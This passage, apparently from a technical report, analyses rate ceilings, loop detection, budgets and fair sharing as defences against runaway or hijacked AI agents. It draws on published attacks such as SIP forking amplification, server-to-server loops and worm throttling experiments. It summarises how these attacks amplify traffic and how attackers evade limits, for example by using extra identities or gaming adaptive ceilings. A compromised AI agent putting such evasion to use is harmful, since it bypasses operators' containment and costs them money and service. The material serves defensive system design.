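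If an agent tries to make 10 requests a second against a per-pair ceiling of 4, after two minutes it has tried 1,200 and the service has accepted about 480. With *K* at 2, the agent then rejects (1,200 − 960) / 1,201, or 20%, of its own requests. It sends 8 a second, of which the service accepts 4 and refuses 4. With *K* at 1.1, the agent would reject 56% of its own requests and send 4.4 a second, and the service would refuse only one for every ten it accepted. Google usually prefers 2 despite the extra refusals, because clients learn sooner that a service is accepting requests again.

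Google reports that the method keeps request rates stable in practice, and that even in large overloads its servers refuse about one request for each one they process. It gives no other measurements and warns that the method may not suit clients that send requests only occasionally. Many agents may be such clients. An agent that calls a service every ten seconds has only 12 requests in its two-minute history, too few for a good estimate.

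All these remedies run on the caller's side, so they restrain only honest agents. The target still needs its own request ceilings to limit the rest.

### Loops and their gain

The loop gain, *g*, is the average number of messages that one message causes after one trip round a cycle of agents. The first message leads to an average of *g* messages after one trip, *g*² after two, and so on, so the average total is 1 + *g* + *g*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1. A gain of 0.5 gives 2 messages in all, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. Making agents slightly more likely to answer each other can therefore multiply the traffic even if every loop still ends.

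At a gain of 1, each message causes exactly one more and the loop persists. If the number varies at random around an average of 1, the loop eventually dies out by chance, but that can take a very long time. At a gain above 1, the number of messages grows exponentially. With a gain of 2 and one trip a second, the twentieth trip carries over a million messages.

A per-pair ceiling of 4 a second with a burst allowance of 10 has very different effects on different loops:

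| Loop | No ceiling | Per-pair ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 0.9 | 10 messages in all | No change |
| Gain 1, one message every 10 seconds | 8,640 a day | No change |
| Gain 1, one message every 20 milliseconds | 4.3 million a day | Ends after 10 messages if the sender gives up when refused; 345,600 a day if the limiter delays messages instead |
| Gain 2, one trip a second | Over a million on the twentieth trip | 4 a second, or 345,600 a day |

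The ceiling helps most with the loop of gain 2, where it turns exponential growth into a constant flow. But the flow never stops, because the 4 messages accepted each second cause 8 more, enough to fill the next second's limit of 4.

A fast loop of gain 1 is easier to stop because only one message is in circulation. That message empties the bucket within a fifth of a second, and a single refusal then ends the loop if no agent retries. If the limiter delays excess messages instead of refusing them, the loop continues at 4 messages a second.

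The slow loop sends one message every ten seconds, which is one fortieth of the ceiling. None of its messages are refused, so alerts on refusals never go off, and at one cent a message it costs $86.40 a day. To stop it with a rate ceiling, the operator would have to set the ceiling below one message every ten seconds, which would also restrict honest agents that send one every second. Agents built on language models can fall into slow loops because they take seconds to write each reply.

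A hop limit or a total budget ends such a loop, though a budget of 400 calls would take 67 minutes to run out. Loop detection lets an agent recognise a request it has already handled. A deadline can also work, provided each agent passes on the time left instead of setting a new deadline for its own message. Google recommends that servers do this, so that if server A allows 30 seconds and spends 7, server B has 23, and if B spends 4, server C has 19. Google's purpose is to avoid work on answers that nobody is waiting for, but a 30-second deadline would also end the slow loop after about three messages.

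### The SIP forking flaw

Hop limits have a weakness when each step can branch, as engineers found when testing internet telephone equipment. A SIP proxy is a server that passes a call request toward the person being called. If that person has registered several addresses, such as a desk phone and a mobile, the proxy can fork the request by sending a copy to each. SIP requests carry a hop limit called Max-Forwards, with a recommended value of 70.

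Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies*, describe an attack that uses two proxies with two accounts on each. The attacker registers every account so that it forwards calls to both accounts on the other proxy. The number of call requests then doubles at each hop until the hop limit reaches zero. After 70 hops, four registrations and one call have produced 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, about 2.4 × 10²¹. The attack also works with one account on one server.

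Engineers tried the attack at a test event for SIP equipment, with more than two proxies and a hop limit of at most 20. After a handful of messages, the proxies began to bombard each other. The test ran for several hours, and Sparks and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost ten days to finish, or trillions of years with a hop limit of 70. A few proxies crashed, restarted and rejoined the attack because they had kept their registrations. On the open internet, stopping the attack might have required all the affected operators to act together.

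The first part of the fix is loop detection, which the standard now requires of any proxy that forks a request. Each proxy already adds an entry to a list in the request, and it now includes in that entry a short code calculated from the fields that decide where the request goes next. If a request comes back with the same code, it has looped and the proxy rejects it. A different code means the request has returned for a new destination, which is legitimate, so the proxy lets it through. With loop detection at every proxy, the attack that could have caused 2⁷¹ requests causes 14.

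The method would need changes for agents that write in ordinary language, because a language model seldom words a request the same way twice, so a code calculated from the text would rarely match. The software around the agents would have to attach an identifier to the task and pass it on with each request.

Loop detection also fails against an attacker with more accounts. If each of *N* accounts forwards to all *N*, copies of a request can pass through the accounts in every possible order before any copy repeats an account, and the total number of requests exceeds *N* factorial. Sparks and colleagues calculate 325 requests for five accounts and 9,864,100 for ten.

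The second part of the fix therefore limits breadth. Each request carries a Max-Breadth value, for which 60 is recommended, and a proxy that forks the request divides that value among the copies, so two copies might get 30 each. A request with a breadth of 1 can go to only one destination at a time. When a branch finishes, the proxy can reuse its share. With a breadth of 4 and eight destinations, a proxy tries four first and starts each of the others as an earlier branch finishes.

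Because proxies can reuse breadth, the limit caps how many branches are active at once but not the total number. Sparks and colleagues say that it spreads an attack's traffic over a longer period, in which operators can notice and intervene, but doesn't reduce the total traffic. A rate ceiling on a growing loop has much the same effect.

They also considered a version without reuse, in which one request could have caused at most 60 others, whatever the attacker did. They rejected it because it would have sharply reduced how far ordinary requests could travel, and some people believed it would break existing systems. They rejected a much lower hop limit for similar reasons. Designers of new agent systems have fewer existing users to protect, so they could more easily adopt the strict version. If an agent with a budget of 100 calls had to give each helper a share of its remaining budget, the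 whole tree would make at most 100 calls, however deep it went.

These limits depend on every intermediary passing them on. Some SIP equipment ends the call request on one side and starts a new one on the other. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) points out that the breadth limit gives no protection if such a device drops the number, and sets rules for what the device must pass on. An agent that reads one message and writes a new one for the next agent can drop the limits in the same way.

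### Endless loops between internet servers

The flaw in SIP was dangerous only with branching, but a loop of gain 1 can also do harm if an attacker can start many such loops with little effort. In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) looked for such loops among public internet servers. In their typical case, two servers each answer an error message with another error message. An attacker sends one server an error message with the other's address forged as the sender. The first server sends an error to the second, the second replies with another, and the exchange continues without further action by the attacker.

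The internet's hop limit for data packets, called time to live, doesn't stop these loops. Routers lower the limit as they forward a packet, but each server in the loop sends a new packet with a fresh limit. A hop limit between agents would fail in the same way if every reply counted as a new task.

The researchers, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, couldn't test every pair among millions of servers. They took these steps instead:

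1. They sent each server up to about 30 hand-written messages that it shouldn't normally answer, such as error messages.
2. They grouped the replies by meaning and sent samples from each group back to all the servers, to learn which kind of message produced which kind of reply.
3. They drew these results as a graph and searched it for cycles, each of which pointed to pairs of servers that could loop.
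4. They tested a sample of the pairs by relaying messages between the two servers at no more than 3 packets a second. They counted a loop as confirmed when it passed 25 packets, and then stopped it.

The January 2024 scans covered domain name servers, time servers, servers for a simple file-transfer protocol, and six older protocols. One of these older protocols, Chargen, answers any message with arbitrary characters. Pan and colleagues estimate that about 296,000 servers were vulnerable and could form billions of looping pairs. They extrapolated the server count from about 373,000 candidates, scaling that number down by the share of sampled pairs that passed the test.

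The estimate could be too low or too high. It probably misses some loops, because hand-written messages can't trigger every possible reply, but it may include loops that last for 25 slow packets and run into a rate limit later. The researchers also warn of a possible overcount in Iran, where censorship equipment on the network, rather than the servers, produced many of the replies.

Some servers sent more than one reply to each message, usually two to nine but sometimes hundreds. A loop that includes such a server can have a gain above 1 and grow exponentially. The researchers also made a domain name server and a file-transfer server loop with each other in their laboratory, because each treated the other's error messages as faulty requests. CISPA knew of no real attack of this kind when it announced the findings in March 2024. Several manufacturers, including Microsoft and Broadcom, confirmed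 that their products were affected.

Pan and colleagues expect that most loops would disappear if servers stopped replying to error messages. This rule is already in the standards for the newer protocols, but many products don't follow it. To prevent loops between different protocols, a server would also have to ignore messages it can't understand, which makes accidental errors harder to diagnose. A server could also reject requests that come from another server's fixed port number, because ordinary clients use temporary ones, though some legitimate software would stop working. Network operators could give the older protocols low priority, so that congested links drop their packets first.

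The researchers also recommend rate limits but don't rely on them. In their tests, most of the loops that started and then stopped before 25 packets had run into a limit on one of the servers. These servers don't resend lost replies, so one dropped packet ends a loop of gain 1. However, slow replies can keep a loop below the limit, and some limits only slow a loop down. Even when a limit ends the loop, the attacker can restart it with one more packet.

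## What ceilings cost legitimate traffic and how they are set

A ceiling that never refused a legitimate request would have to exceed every legitimate agent's peak request rate, and a ceiling that high would do little to contain a hijacked agent. Operators therefore have to accept that some legitimate requests will fail. How many fail depends on how uneven legitimate traffic is, and agent traffic is very uneven.

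Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, analysed 11.7 million calls to language models on a large platform for general-purpose agents. The median task needed two calls. Among tasks that people started, the 90th percentile was 12 calls and the 99th was 39. The busiest 5% of sessions made 56% of all calls, so a single ceiling for everyone would mostly restrict a few heavy users, who may be doing nothing wrong.

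Coding agents vary even more. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 43 developers used two of them. Each developer request led to a median of 2 tool calls, with a mean of 10.8 and a 99th percentile of 113. Most of these calls ran commands or handled files and didn't go to other agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to traffic between agents. The number of users isn't a good guide either. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) examines a research application in which the software itself started over 89% of the model calls.

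The timing is uneven too. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that sessions in three deployed applications spent far more time idle than working, so an agent's average request rate is a poor estimate of its rate while it works. Schedules can also make many normally quiet callers send requests together. Stripe, a payments company, describes a customer whose monthly billing job ran for thousands of accounts at once and exceeded the rate limit. A single agent may be less prone to bursts than its branching plans suggest. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, only 0.225% of the pairs of sibling calls overlapped in time when work split into branches. If calls between agents follow the same pattern, legitimate bursts will hit the per-target ceiling more often than the per-pair one.

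### One refusal in a long task

Suppose the limiter refuses 1% of calls, the agent never retries, and a task fails if any of its calls fails. A task of 50 calls then has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, chance of finishing. Each failed task wastes 22 successful calls on average. For 99% of 50-call tasks to finish, the limiter could refuse at most one call in 5,000.

A ceiling that refuses 1% of calls has little effect on short tasks. With Zhu and colleagues' figures, a request that needs 2 calls would finish 98% of the time, and one that needs 113 would finish 32% of the time. This calculation assumes that refusals are independent, but in practice an empty bucket often refuses several calls in a row, so the same 1% refusal rate would affect fewer tasks.

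The assumption that agents can't recover comes partly from experience. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) ran 11 coding agents at once on one API key, and three failed after connection errors, each having used about 45,000 model tokens. The researchers then built a proxy that queues the agents' calls and retries failed ones. In simulations with 10 or more agents, 72–100% failed without the proxy and 0–18% with it. Retrying mattered most, since 7 of 11 agents failed when it was switched off. But the simulated agents were designed to give up at the first error, so the simulations can't show how often real agents do. The tests with real models couldn't show this either, because those servers queued requests themselves and no agent failed with or without the proxy.

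In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) gave agents built on two older models a mixture of timeouts, rate-limit refusals and damaged replies. Agents with a simple design recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), while agents that also reflected on their mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). If agents recovered from refusals at the simpler design's 81% rate, the 50-call task would finish about 91% of the time instead of 60%.

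A service can also avoid refusing calls halfway through a task. *Ensuring Fair LLM Serving Amid Diverse Applications* (2024) proposes throttling whole interactions, which may contain several model calls, so that the service doesn't waste work it has already done. To apply this between agents, each request would have to carry a task identifier that the target can trust. Each task would also need a total budget, or a hijacked agent could send unlimited requests within one admitted task.

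### False alarms across many pairs

Small error rates add up when an operator watches many pairs. If the 20 agents in the running example also call one another, there are 380 ordered pairs. Suppose the operator sets each pair's per-minute ceiling at the 99.9th percentile of its honest traffic, which an honest pair exceeds in one minute out of a thousand. There are 380 × 1,440 = 547,200 pair-minutes in a day, and honest traffic exceeds a ceiling in about 547 of them.

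That is one every two and a half minutes. If each raised an alert that took five minutes to check, they would create more than 45 hours of work a day. If the pairs are busy at the same times, the alerts come in clusters, but the daily average is the same.

To limit false alarms to one a day, the operator would need to set the ceilings at about the 99.9998th percentile. Each pair would reach that level once in 380 days, so estimating it directly would take more than a year of records for every pair, and agents rarely do the same work for that long.

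### Choosing a value

An operator can use observed traffic to choose an initial ceiling. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes how Stripe first runs a new limiter without blocking any requests and checks which ones it would have blocked. This directly measures how the limiter would affect honest callers. However, the observed traffic may include abuse or a loop that nobody noticed, and a new agent has no traffic history.

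Ceilings can also be set from the target's capacity. AWS's *How do you regulate inbound request rates?* recommends raising the load gradually to find the steady rate a service can handle, and applying a sudden load to find the burst it can handle. In the running example, such tests would give the capacity of 50 requests a second, and the per-target ceiling of 40 leaves a fifth spare. Splitting that ceiling equally among the 20 callers would give each 2 requests a second. This would guarantee that they never overload the target, but a busy caller would have its extra requests refused even when the others are idle.

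Google instead lets quotas add up to more than capacity, assuming that customers won't all reach their limits at once. In its example, four large customers have quotas totaling 13,000 processors on a service that has 10,000. The excess is proportionally larger in the running example, where 20 per-pair ceilings of 4 add up to twice the per-target ceiling. The assumption is reasonable for honest callers whose busy periods are unrelated, but much less so for hijacked agents that run the same software.

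The ceiling can also follow from the greatest loss that the operator will tolerate. If that loss is *L*, each request does at most *h* of harm and detection takes time *T*, then the bound *h*(*b* + *rT*) gives the highest acceptable refill rate:

*r* = (*L*/*h* − *b*) / *T*

Figures for loss are usually rough. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating software-writing agents, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of model tokens before anyone noticed. It recommends a cap on total cost, with a warning at 80% of the cap, slower service at 90% and a stop at 100%.

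These methods can give quite different answers for the same pair. Suppose the 99.9th percentile of honest traffic is 180 requests a minute, the operator will accept a loss of $10 at one cent a request, and detection takes ten minutes:

| Starting point | Calculation | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Observed traffic | 180 requests ÷ 60 seconds | 3 a second |
| Capacity, split equally | 40 ÷ 20 callers | 2 a second |
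| Tolerable loss | (1,000 − 10) ÷ 600 seconds | 1.65 a second |

The example's ceiling of 4 requests a second favours honest callers but allows a loss of up to $24.10. A ceiling of 1.65 keeps the loss to $10 but refuses many more honest requests in busy minutes. If the operator could tolerate a loss of only $5, the ceiling would be 0.82 a second, below the agent's ordinary rate of 1. No rate ceiling could then both admit ordinary traffic and keep the loss tolerable, so the operator would have to shorten detection, reduce what one request can do or add a total budget. Slow detection can also push the ceiling below the ordinary rate. With a detection time of one day and a tolerable loss of $10, the agent could send only one request every 87 seconds.

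### Rate against burst allowance

A lower rate with a larger bucket can suit honest agents better without raising the tolerable loss. Both buckets below let through 1,000 requests in ten minutes:

| Bucket | Wait for the last of 100 honest calls sent at once | Accepted in 10 seconds | Accepted in 10 minutes | Accepted in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units, refilling at 1.65 a second | 55 seconds | 26 | 1,000 | 5,950 |
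| 100 units, refilling at 1.5 a second | None | 115 | 1,000 | 5,500 |

The larger bucket greatly helps an honest agent that is often idle, while a patient attacker gains nothing from it over ten minutes and loses slightly over an hour. This trade-off works only while the refill rate stays above the honest agent's average request rate. If the bucket refilled at 1 request a second or less, an agent that averages 1 request a second would seldom have a full bucket when it needed one.

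The larger bucket is dangerous if requests can do harm quickly or many callers go wrong at the same time. It would let through 100 deletions or payments at once. If all 20 callers emptied full buckets of 100 together, they would send 2,000 requests, which would take the service 40 seconds to process, so the per-target limiter would need a much smaller burst allowance of its own.

### Sharing a per-target ceiling

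Suppose attackers control 10 of the 20 callers, and each sends its permitted 4 requests a second. The 10 honest callers send 1 each. Total demand is 50 requests a second against a per-target ceiling of 40, so the service has to refuse 10 requests a second.

If the service cuts everyone in proportion, each caller keeps 80% of its requests, so each attacker gets 3.2 a second and each honest caller gets 0.8. At a 20% refusal rate, a 50-call task without retries would finish only about once in 70,000 attempts. Serving requests in order of arrival has roughly the same result, because the callers who send the most requests take most of the places.

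Max-min fair sharing gives small callers all they ask for before large callers get more. Formally, an allocation is max-min fair if nobody's share can grow without shrinking the share of someone who has the same or less. For one service, the algorithm is:

1. Divide the available capacity equally among the callers that don't yet have a share. Here that is 40 ÷ 20 = 2 a second.
2. Give every caller that wants no more than this amount exactly what it wants. The 10 honest callers get 1 each.
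3. Subtract those shares and return to step 1 with the remaining callers. There are 30 requests a second left for 10 attackers, or 3 each.
4. Stop when every remaining caller wants more than the equal amount, and give each of them that amount. The attackers want 4 each, so they get 3.

Honest callers now keep all their requests, and only the attackers lose any. *Fair sharing of resources in a supply network with constraints* (2011) describes water-filling, a more general form of the method for callers that use several services. All the rates rise together until one service is full, then the rates through that service stop rising while the rest continue.

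A service can approximate these shares with fair queuing, keeping a queue for each caller and serving the queues in turn. Researchers have tested this in name servers, which look up internet addresses. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, prefer it to fixed limits per minute because it lets busy clients use capacity that others leave idle. They also point out that serving equal numbers of requests can be unfair. If one client's requests take 2,000 model tokens each and another's take 200, taking turns gives the first client ten times as much service. Their scheduler therefore counts the model tokens each client has used and serves the client with the lowest count. When a client returns after a quiet spell, the scheduler raises its count so that the client can't claim all the service it missed.

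Max-min sharing protects only callers whose needs are below the equal share. If the honest callers each wanted 3 requests a second during a busy period, every caller would get 2, and the honest callers would lose a third of their requests. Attackers can also weaken the protection by using extra identities. If each attacker used five names, 60 callers would share the 40 requests a second, and each honest caller would get only 0.67.

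Fair sharing alone doesn't limit abuse either. With one compromised caller and 19 honest ones, it would let the compromised caller use the 21 requests a second that the others didn't need, or 12,600 in ten minutes. The per-pair ceiling would allow 2,410. In this case, the ceiling contains the attack by leaving capacity unused, which Sheng and colleagues regard as waste.

### Delay or refusal

Suppose an honest agent sends 30 requests at once to a service that accepts a burst of 10 and then 4 per second. If the service refuses the excess requests, 20 fail, but if it delays them, all 30 succeed and the last waits 5 seconds. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, calls in an automatic tool loop started a median of 8.3 seconds apart, so an occasional 5-second wait would slow many agents only moderately. If 1% of the calls in a 50-call task each waited 5 seconds, the average task would take 2.5 seconds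 longer, whereas refusing those calls would make 40% of tasks fail.

Delaying a request instead of rejecting it keeps a connection open, and a caller that times out may send a second copy while the first is still in the queue. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many computers, lets the operator choose between an immediate 429 and a queue, as its *API Priority and Fairness* documentation describes. Longer queues absorb larger bursts but add waiting time and use more memory.

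Queues can also cause deadlock between services that call each other. If requests from agents A and B fill every place at a service, and each needs another call to the same service before it can finish, those calls wait behind the requests that need them. Kubernetes suggests giving such follow-up calls a higher priority or exempting them from the queue. Exemption removes the deadlock, but an attacker that can make its own requests look like follow-ups can then send them uncounted.

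Honest agents can avoid some delays and refusals by sending fewer requests. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, asks agents to store the list of available tools instead of fetching it before every call.

### Fixed and adaptive ceilings

A fixed ceiling is predictable, so a caller can plan around it, but it may be needlessly strict at night and too loose when the service is failing. An adaptive ceiling changes with the state of the service. HiveMind, for example, limits the number of calls open at once. It raises the limit by half a call after a period of acceptable response times and halves it after an error or a slow period. A limit of 8 would fall to 4 after one error and take eight good periods to recover. In a simulation with 11 agents, one failed with this control switched off and none failed with it on, which is too small a difference to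 show how much the control helps.

Some adaptive schemes are based on the caller's behavior instead. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), some language model providers also limit how quickly use can rise, so a sharp increase can lead to refusals below the published ceiling. This may catch a runaway agent early, but an honest agent that starts work after a quiet hour produces much the same pattern of requests.

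An attacker can exploit a ceiling that learns from past traffic. If the operator sets it each week at 20% above the previous week's peak, a hijacked agent that always uses its full allowance can raise the ceiling from 4 requests a second to more than 40 in 13 weeks. The operator can prevent this by setting a fixed maximum and letting the ceiling adapt only below it. Airbnb's data store gives each caller a fixed quota, measured in units that reflect how many resources an operation uses, and a separate layer drops or delays traffic when the service slows down.

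Adaptive limits can also swing back and forth. Tarjan warns that a service that drops traffic, recovers and readmits everything at once will soon be overloaded again. Stripe changes the amount of traffic it drops gradually, and found a suitable rate of change by trial and error.

### Equal treatment or priorities

Max-min sharing treats all callers alike, although some requests matter more. Google sorts requests into four classes by how much damage their failure would do, and refuses the least important first. Follow-up calls inherit the class of the request that caused them, which suits agents that split up tasks. Stripe reserves part of its capacity for critical operations, such as creating a charge. With a 20% reserve, the service in the running example would keep 8 of its 40 places for critical requests.

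Priorities work only if callers can't choose their own. A hijacked agent would mark everything as critical, so the operator should assign the class. Uber does this for each combination of caller and operation. *Overload Control for Scaling WeChat Microservices* (2018) describes a related problem in the messaging service WeChat. The system ranks requests by type of business and then by user. Its designers had also tried ranking by login session, but they preferred ranking by user because logging in again doesn't change a user's rank.

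Even correctly assigned priorities don't separate harmless requests from harmful ones. A payment may be critical to the business and also be what the attacker wants, in which case the attacker can use the capacity reserved for critical requests. Important requests that can do serious damage need their own per-pair ceiling or a person's approval.

### Loose ceilings with quick detection, or tight ones

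The argument for loose ceilings is that a low rate hinders honest callers every day, while attacks are rare. Under the example's ceiling of 4 requests a second, a hijacked agent that the operator cuts off within one minute gets 250 requests through. Under a tighter ceiling of 1.5 a second with the same burst allowance, an agent that goes unnoticed for ten minutes gets 910 through. Quick detection therefore limits abuse more than the lower rate does, and it doesn't restrict honest bursts.

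Detection may be slow, though. If it takes an hour, the loose ceiling lets through 14,410 requests and the tight one 5,410. To react within a minute, the operator has to act on a single unusual minute, and at the 99.9th percentile the 380 pairs produce about 547 of those a day. Automatic cut-offs at that threshold would interrupt honest agents far more often than hijacked ones.

Tight ceilings are appealing because they work even if nobody notices the attack. An operator can start low and raise the limit for callers who show that they need more. But *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that defences of this kind keep services available by sacrificing finished tasks or the quality of results, and need careful tuning. People also work around restrictive limits by, for example, registering more identities or asking for exemptions. Tarjan recommends a switch to turn off a faulty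 limiter, and letting requests through if the limiter breaks. That is sensible for a payments company worried about lost sales, but it lets an attacker who can crash the limiter send requests without a ceiling.

The better choice depends mainly on whether the operator can undo the harm. For searches and other reads that take little compute, a loose ceiling with a slower second bucket behind it does little to hinder honest agents and still limits a long attack. For payments, deletions and messages to strangers, even one minute at 4 requests a second may be too much, and a tight ceiling will rarely stop honest agents because they make few of these calls.

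## Experiments on slowing computer worms

Messages to strangers should have a tight ceiling because one compromised agent can use them to compromise others. Computer worms spread in a similar way, and in the early 2000s security researchers tested limits against them on real machines. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It looks for a machine with a particular security flaw, uses the flaw to get in, and sends over a copy of itself, which then does the same. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) reports that the worm Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours in July 2001.

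Antivirus software of the time compared incoming programs with known examples, so it could do little about a new worm until a specialist had analysed it. Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, instead limited what an infected machine could send out. A machine with their limiter can still catch a worm, but the limiter helps protect the machines it would have infected next.

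### How fast a worm spreads

Suppose each infected machine tries *c* new targets a minute, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. Early on, nearly all the vulnerable machines are still uninfected, so each infected machine infects others at a rate of *cp* a minute. The number of infected machines then grows as *e*^(*cpt*), where *t* is the time in minutes. It doubles every ln 2/(*cp*) minutes, so halving the contact rate *c* doubles the doubling time.

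If someone disconnects each infected machine after a detection time *T*, the machine makes *cT* attempts and infects *cpT* others on average. This number works like the loop gain of a message loop, and the spread dies out if it is below 1. With *p* = 0.02 and a detection time of 30 minutes:

| New contacts a minute | Doubling time if nobody intervenes | Machines that each infected machine infects in 30 minutes |
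|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 minutes | 0.6 |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 3 |

At one contact a minute, the first infection leads to an average of 2.5 infections in all, counting itself. At five a minute, it would lead on average to 3 machines in the next generation, 9 in the one after and 729 in the sixth, though about 6% of the time the worm would die out early by chance. An outbreak can keep growing only above 1.67 contacts a minute, or 50 contacts in the half hour before detection. If detection took a day, the ceiling would have to be below one new contact every 29 minutes.

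A modest change in the ceiling can therefore determine whether an outbreak ends or grows, whereas the harm that one agent does by itself falls only in proportion to the ceiling. But an operator seldom knows *p* before an outbreak, so it is hard to tell whether a given ceiling is low enough to end one.

### The virus throttle

Williamson, in *Throttling Viruses* (2002), noticed that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A healthy machine makes fewer connections, and many of them go to machines that it has used recently. He proposed a limit on connections to new machines, which is a new-contact limit in the terms used here. In the version that Twycross and Williamson built at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, the throttle inspects every packet that would open a connection and follows these steps:

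1. If the target is one of the five on a list of recent targets, the connection goes ahead at once.
2. If the list has fewer than five entries, the throttle adds the new target and lets the connection through.
3. Otherwise, the connection request joins a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same target. That target replaces the oldest one on the list. If the queue is empty and the list is full, the throttle just removes the oldest target, which makes room for one new contact.
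5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further attempts by the machine to open a connection.

The 2002 proposal relied on the growing queue to delay a worm. Twycross and Williamson added a full stop when the queue reached 100 requests, because the queue on healthy machines rarely held more than a few and one that long was strong evidence of a worm. Below 100, they chose to delay requests instead of refusing them, so that a false alarm would hold up a user only briefly.

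A worm that tries *s* new targets a second adds *s* − 1 requests to the queue each second, so it reaches the full stop after about 100/(*s* − 1) seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured this time with a single infected Windows machine behind a gateway. They used the real worm Nimda and a harmless test worm they had written, which could only "infect" machines where they had already installed it. For Slammer, a worm that uses a simpler kind of network message, they used a version of the throttle designed for those messages.

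| Worm | New connections a second | Calculated time to full stop | Measured time | Connections let out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.3 s | 5.44 s | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.6 s | 2.34 s | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 1.0 s | 0.91 s | 1 |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.5 s | 0.02 s | 0 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.84 s | 0.25 s | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.12 s | 0.02 s | 0 |

The calculation fits the test worm well up to 100 connections a second. But at a steady 200 a second, only four requests could have arrived in 0.02 seconds, so the fastest worms probably sent theirs in bursts. Nimda's speed is also uncertain. Twycross and Williamson list it at 120 connections a second in their table but about 200 in their text, while *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, by Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, gives about 400. The calculation predicts the measured 0.25 seconds if the speed was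 400. These discrepancies don't change the main result that a fast worm makes at most a few connections before the throttle cuts the machine off.

Most of that success comes from the full stop. With a limit of one new target a second and no full stop, Nimda would have made 1,800 new contacts in half an hour instead of one. The limit helped by creating a queue whose length revealed the worm, which cut detection time from minutes or hours to a fraction of a second.

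Williamson also designed a throttle for e-mail, because an e-mail virus sends messages much faster than a person does and to different addresses.

### Sixteen machines and a real worm

To see how the throttle affects an outbreak, Twycross and Williamson built an isolated network of 16 machines, each running a version of Windows that Nimda could infect. They infected one machine, recorded when each of the others became infected, and repeated the experiment ten times for each level of protection.

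| Machines with the throttle | Spread of the worm | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | Normal |
| 25% | About as fast as without the throttle | Down by about 25% |
| 50% | About as fast as without the throttle | Down by more than half |
| 75% | About half the machines in the same time, and still not all after 70 minutes | Down to about 10% |
| 100% | None | Quickly falls to zero |

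Traffic fell roughly in proportion to the number of throttled machines, because each one stops sending traffic almost immediately after infection. This reduction is useful in itself, since worms often did their damage by overloading routers. However, the number of infections barely changed until three quarters of the machines had the throttle. The test network had only sixteen machines, few enough that even a few unprotected ones had time to find all the others, so the percentages may not apply to larger networks.

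Twycross and Williamson separately looked at how the throttle affects ordinary users, which the experiment didn't measure. Several researchers ran the throttle on their own machines and reported no slower connections. The team also recorded traffic on Hewlett-Packard's internal network and fed it through a simulated throttle, which let most of it through without delay and flagged none of it as a worm. The team describes these results as preliminary, and they come from a network of office computers at the company that developed the throttle.

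### Worms slower than the limit

A worm that tries at most one new target a second never builds up a queue, so the throttle neither slows it nor detects it. If a worm tries two a second, the throttle cuts it off after about 100 seconds, by which time it has made about 100 new contacts. The throttle is therefore most effective against fast worms, which are also the easiest to notice without it.

How dangerous a slow worm is depends on *p*, the probability that an attempt finds a vulnerable machine. About 360,000 machines were vulnerable to Code Red, and the worm picked its targets at random from about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so one attempt in 11,930 found a victim. At Code Red's observed speed of 6 attempts a second, the number of infected machines would double every 23 minutes. The throttle would not delay a version that made one attempt every two seconds, and infections would double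 every 4.6 hours. Unless somebody intervened, that version could still spread from one machine to more than a thousand in two days.

Sellke and colleagues therefore propose limiting the total number of different addresses that a machine may contact over weeks, however slowly it contacts them. They model a worm as a branching process, in which every infected machine independently infects a random number of others. If a machine may make *M* attempts before someone checks it, it infects *Mp* others on average. By a standard theorem, the process is certain to die out only if this average is no more than 1, so *M* must be at most 1/*p*, which is 11,930 attempts for Code Red and 35,791 for Slammer. This is the same condition as before, with the total number of contacts in place of *cT*. The worm's speed does not affect the condition, because a faster worm only reaches the limit sooner.

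A budget just below the threshold guarantees that an outbreak ends, but it can still grow large first. Suppose ten machines have Code Red at the start. With a budget of 10,000, an outbreak infects 58 machines on average, but one in twenty infects more than 150. With a budget of 5,000, 95% of outbreaks infect at most 27. Sellke and colleagues simulated the larger budget 1,000 times, and the results closely matched these calculations. They acknowledge that the method may work best only if every machine has the limit, as in both the model and the simulation.

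A budget of 5,000 different addresses would have caused little disruption. In 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, 97% of the machines contacted fewer than 100 different addresses, and the busiest contacted about 4,000. When a machine reaches its budget, the operator takes it off the network and checks it for infection before resetting the count. The operator also checks every machine at the end of the period. Without these checks, a worm could resume spreading each time the count was reset.

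### Several time windows at once

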